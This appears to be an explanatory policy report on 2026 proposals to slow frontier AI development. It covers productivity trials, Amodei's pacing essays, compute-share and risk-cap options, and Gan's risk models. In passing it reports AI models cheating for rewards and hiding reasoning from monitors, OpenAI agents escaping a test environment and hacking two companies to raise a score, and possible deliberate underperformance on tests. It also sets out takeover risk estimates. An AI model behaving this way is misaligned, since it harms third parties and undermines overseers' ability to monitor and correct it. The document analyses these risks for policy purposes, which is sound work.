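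A company's staff are good at finding a model's faults in the kind of work they do, such as programming and research. But they don't represent the public well, since few of them are children, fraudsters or people in a mental health crisis. There are also too few of them to reliably reveal rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000. If 5,000 staff use it, there is about a 5 percent chance of even one case, whereas 500 million users would include about 5,000 cases. Harms that arise only when many people use a model won't appear inside a company at all.

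By late 2026 some staff wanted to keep the strongest models at this stage. On 24 November the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their main concerns were that models learn to cheat for rewards in training and increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that one option under discussion was to offer the models' abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

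OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The sources were anonymous, and nobody has published how many employees share these doubts. But Anthropic is right about internal models, as the case of OpenAI's long-running model had already shown. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but not from a model that escapes its restrictions while staff are using it.

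### Finding out whether the benefits are real

Keeping a useful model from the public also deprives people of its benefits, and developers need more than users' impressions to judge how large those benefits are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task.

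The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. After finishing, they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent. Economists had forecast a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning researchers had forecast 38 percent. The programmers were working on large, mature projects that they knew very well, and fewer than half of them had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to other settings or later models.

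METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The estimates from this trial and two later METR studies span a very wide range. The table converts changes in time to speed, so 1 means no effect and 2 means twice as fast.

| Evidence | Speed with AI compared with without it |
|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025: programmers' forecast | 1.32 |
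| First trial, early 2025: measured | 0.84 |
| Second trial: ten returning programmers | 1.22 (range 0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial: 47 new programmers | 1.04 (range 0.92 to 1.18) |
| Transcripts of seven METR staff using AI, January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 |
| Survey of 349 technical workers, early 2026 | 3 (median) |

METR (2026) considers the second trial unreliable because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. AI then saves 20 percent of the total time, but if the programmer submits only the other six, the trial finds no saving. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it can't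 say by how much. Such trials become harder to run as people depend more on a technology, because fewer of them are willing to work without it.

The higher figures also have problems. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and treats the result as a loose upper limit. Time savings can also overstate the value gained. If a worker uses AI to quickly build a chart that nobody needed, the estimate counts hours saved, but the worker gains little. When METR (2026) asked the 349 workers how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

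Speeding up one stage of work may also just move the delay to the next. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who found that programmers with AI produced 30 percent more code but not significantly more finished software. The average time to review a change rose from 7 days to 10.5. Repairs similarly became the bottleneck in Project Glasswing.

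Medicine offers a better example of how to measure a benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44 percent. Unlike METR's programmers, the radiologists could not keep the most suitable cases out of the trial, and the researchers counted cancers instead of asking whether AI had helped.

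Even so, a higher detection rate doesn't prove that patients benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better measure, since these are often cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers with less work, but weaker evidence that it protects women from dangerous ones.

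## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some of the listed signatories denied signing. By autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower progress.

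### From a six-month pause to a brake

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

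Technical researchers seem to learn from waiting only once development has produced something worth studying. This seems less true of rules and institutions. In 2023, governments could have started working out how to inspect AI companies without waiting for a stronger model, though the six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute would probably have been too short to finish. The institute later dropped the fixed period. Its 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

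The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They gave two reasons: AI may soon accelerate its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces most of the text. Nolan (2026) reported a day after the letter, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories included senior executives.

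A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better test score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the signatories asked only for governments to have the option to slow AI development later, not for a pause. There is no agreement yet on when to use that option, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree among themselves.

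### Four ways to slow down

In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options for slowing frontier AI development. The group would introduce them mostly in order, but would use only one of the second and third.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They can stockpile training data beforehand |
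| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when the danger is lower |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | Risk estimates are subjective and open to pressure |

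The requirement to publish safety research is meant to help because auditors would struggle to tell that research from work that makes models more capable. If a company has to publish everything it does with its safety compute, it gains little by using that compute for capabilities, because its competitors get the results too. But it may then keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the rule worked.

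The group considers the risk cap the best option if regulators can run it well. In its worked example, automating AI research at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap reduces that to around 40 percent. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together reach about 42 percent. The group itself calls the 1 percent threshold enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours.

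It would start pacing aggressively at the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all want to try moderate pacing now.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned these into five principles for legislation. He wants risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and a rule for pacing the frontier as a whole.

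Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the speed limit as a waiting period during which a much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models, except in safety work. The wait would last for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. For the broader pacing rule, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on training compute, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. An agency could block a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

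Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit caps how far a technology may advance by each date. Amodei's proposed wait delays one use of a finished model, so a company could still make a very large jump from one model to the next. Only the capability thresholds would limit the size of that jump, and they are the least developed part of the plan.

How much the wait helps also depends on what people can learn during it. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's progress would fit into 90 days but not 60. The biology trial with novices took about eight months from start to publication, so it would fit into neither. Meanwhile, the company could sell the model to the public. Society would then learn from its use before the model sped up research, but customers would also be the first to encounter its faults.

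Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that this is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models would keep working during the waits.

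Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company has put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

### Measuring the pace of research

A rule that responds to the pace of AI progress needs a way to measure that pace. One candidate is METR's task-length measure, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to half. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated it at 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. A regulator could not enforce a 20-hour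 threshold with such an imprecise estimate. Adding longer tasks would help, but people need days to complete each one, so the measure tends to fall behind the models.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests on one scale, so it can still compare models after some tests become too easy. Its units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and nobody knows how much danger ten more points would add. Like any average, it can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. The AI Futures Project suggests focusing such an index on risky abilities and including private tests, which companies can't train for. It also worries that a company might train its models to do badly on the tests on purpose. Auditors could look for this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research.

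In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal, which comes closer to measuring the feedback loop that worries Amodei. Models choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, which separates research judgement from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, eight tasks is a small sample, and a company could train a model on similar tasks without making it better at research in general.

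All three measures require access to the model, so outsiders can't use them until a company releases it or gives them access. Amodei wrote in September that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year came only in November and relied heavily on internal data. This lag will grow if companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

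Another internal figure, the share of code written by AI, is easier to misread. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI now does 80 percent of it instantly, research is about 1.7 times as fast. It would be only twice as fast if AI did all the coding, so any large further speedup has to come from automating other work, which the share of code doesn't measure. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would have companies publish information on how far they have automated their research, which would help outsiders most if it covered that other work too.

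### Running a model and advancing to the next

All these proposals assume that people will use the extra time to make AI safer. In the economics paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how productive safety research would have to be for a regulator to limit both the danger and the delay. Gan models the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, the leading lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab uses half of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers.

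The hazard here is the chance per month of losing control of AI. Let F be capability, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Then

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of running a model at level F, which continues for as long as the model exists. The term with k(F) is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which stops during a pause. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

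A lab that advances at half speed spends twice as long at each level, so without new safety knowledge it doubles its exposure to the first danger. Its exposure to the second stays the same because it still takes the same steps. Slowing down can therefore increase the total risk. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares of compute like those in the table would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule requiring older models for research would raise it by 16.8 points, though with a lag of 21 months rather than nine.

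### A 57-fold reduction in 30 months

Gan then adds promises that the regulator will keep three companies' combined hazard below about 4.9 percent a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. That limit is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American companies stopped.

Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The rate can be above 1 because it measures how fast the risk builds up. At this rate, disaster would probably come within weeks. To bring the danger down to the ceiling, S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.

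To estimate how fast S can grow, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that risk could fall from 75 to 40 percent, and assumes that this takes a year's pause. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute then removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using all the compute increases learning only 2.7-fold, because of diminishing returns, so S grows by at most 0.236 a month:

minimum time = 4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

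Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay of 12 months gives the lab 30 in total. If safety research were less productive than assumed, the 17.2 months would grow in proportion. At 57% of the assumed productivity (17.2 ÷ 30), they would fill all 30 months, and below that no plan could keep both promises.

Even 0.57 isn't enough in practice, because the lab also needs compute to develop the models. In Gan's solution, learn-then-replay, the lab stops advancing for the first 12 months and uses all its compute for safety research. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research.

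This plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The year of learning then adds 1.96 to S and the replay adds 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The total exceeds 4.05 because the last step also brings the danger of advancing, which doubles the final hazard.

At that productivity, the plan carries an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. At the assumed productivity, the risk is 2 percent under the plan and 75 percent at full speed. The plan's risks are much lower than the ceiling alone would guarantee, because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. Spending 30 months at the ceiling would carry a 77 percent risk.

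In this version, customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator sure of the assumed productivity could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and some service to customers during the replay. That version loses 4.1 percent of the value over five years and also leaves an 8 percent risk. The 30-month version seems unrealistic for a private company. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling whatever the lab does, but a company with no paying customers for two and a half years would struggle to buy that compute.

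Gan also asks when a 12-month pause would do the most good, which bears on the argument for waiting until there are better models to study. Gan finds that pausing at once is best, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting is clearly better only if half of the early safety knowledge also loses its value as models advance. It is then best to start the pause about nine months in, which lowers the risk from 30 to 27 percent.

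### The numbers are judgements

Gan stresses that the scenario's inputs are judgements, not estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent full-speed risk is the AI Futures Project's worked example, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan lowers the ceiling in step with the full-speed risk, so the required reduction stays 57-fold even if the risk is smaller. If a regulator instead kept the ceiling at 4.9 percent a month and put the full-speed risk at 10 percent, the hazard would have to fall only about 4-fold, which would take about six months.

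The model is more useful for identifying what to measure. If half of today's safety knowledge didn't apply to later AI models, learn-then-replay would need to be more productive than the model assumes. Researchers could begin to test how much carries over by checking whether methods developed on one generation of AI models still work on the next.

### If rivals keep going

Competition is the objection that Amodei and the AI Futures Project take most seriously. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing for commercial leadership, which finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost.

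Anthropic's six-week delay may not achieve much unless other companies follow. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. On 29 September six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it covers safety controls and audits, not the speed of development.

A shared American rule would not bind China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that American companies can't yet keep their models safe from foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China a stronger model to steal. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips.

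The size of the lead matters a lot. The next table applies the formulas from Gan's first paper to other permitted delays and gives productivity as a share of the assumed value.

| Permitted delay | Least productivity any plan needs | Productivity learn-then-replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

With a permitted delay of only three months, learn-then-replay fails even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If an agreement with China allowed a two-year delay, the strategy would work with less than half that productivity. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, which would keep such an agreement possible.

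### Who would control the brake

Others fear that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would shut out competitors, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so they would spare small companies but still burden any that catch up.

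The worry about regulators is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project concedes that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas minimum shares of compute treat every company alike and are easier to check. This is a good reason to start with the cruder rule of minimum shares, even if a well-run risk cap would be better.

A company could also follow the letter of the rules without serving their purpose. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a determined company couldn't game. OpenAI, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, wants democratic processes, rather than any one company, to decide the pace. But officials making that decision would still need evidence, most of which the companies hold.

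### What people lose by waiting

Slower progress also delays medicines and other benefits. Amodei knows this argument well, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some rules would sacrifice less than a long pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers moving compute from customers to safety research without slowing the development of better models. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the dangerous period, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent or, if it started at 25 percent, to 14 percent.

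*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that making AI safer need not slow it down much. It proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now and building the government's ability to regulate later. This approach fits well with the staff letter's request for tools, but it relies on officials recognising when to act and still having time to do so.

Some critics think the proposals restrict AI development too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was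 wrong.

### Whether capability sets the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore put more weight on reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

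This argument is strong for harms that come from wide use. Schools, hospitals and employers take years to change how they work, so regulators have time to learn even if the models improve quickly. The argument is weaker for dangers that arise during development. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, so the harm did not depend on any organisation adopting them. Better security at those companies might have stopped the agents, so resilience helps here too, but Project Glasswing showed how slowly people repair software even when they know where the flaws are.
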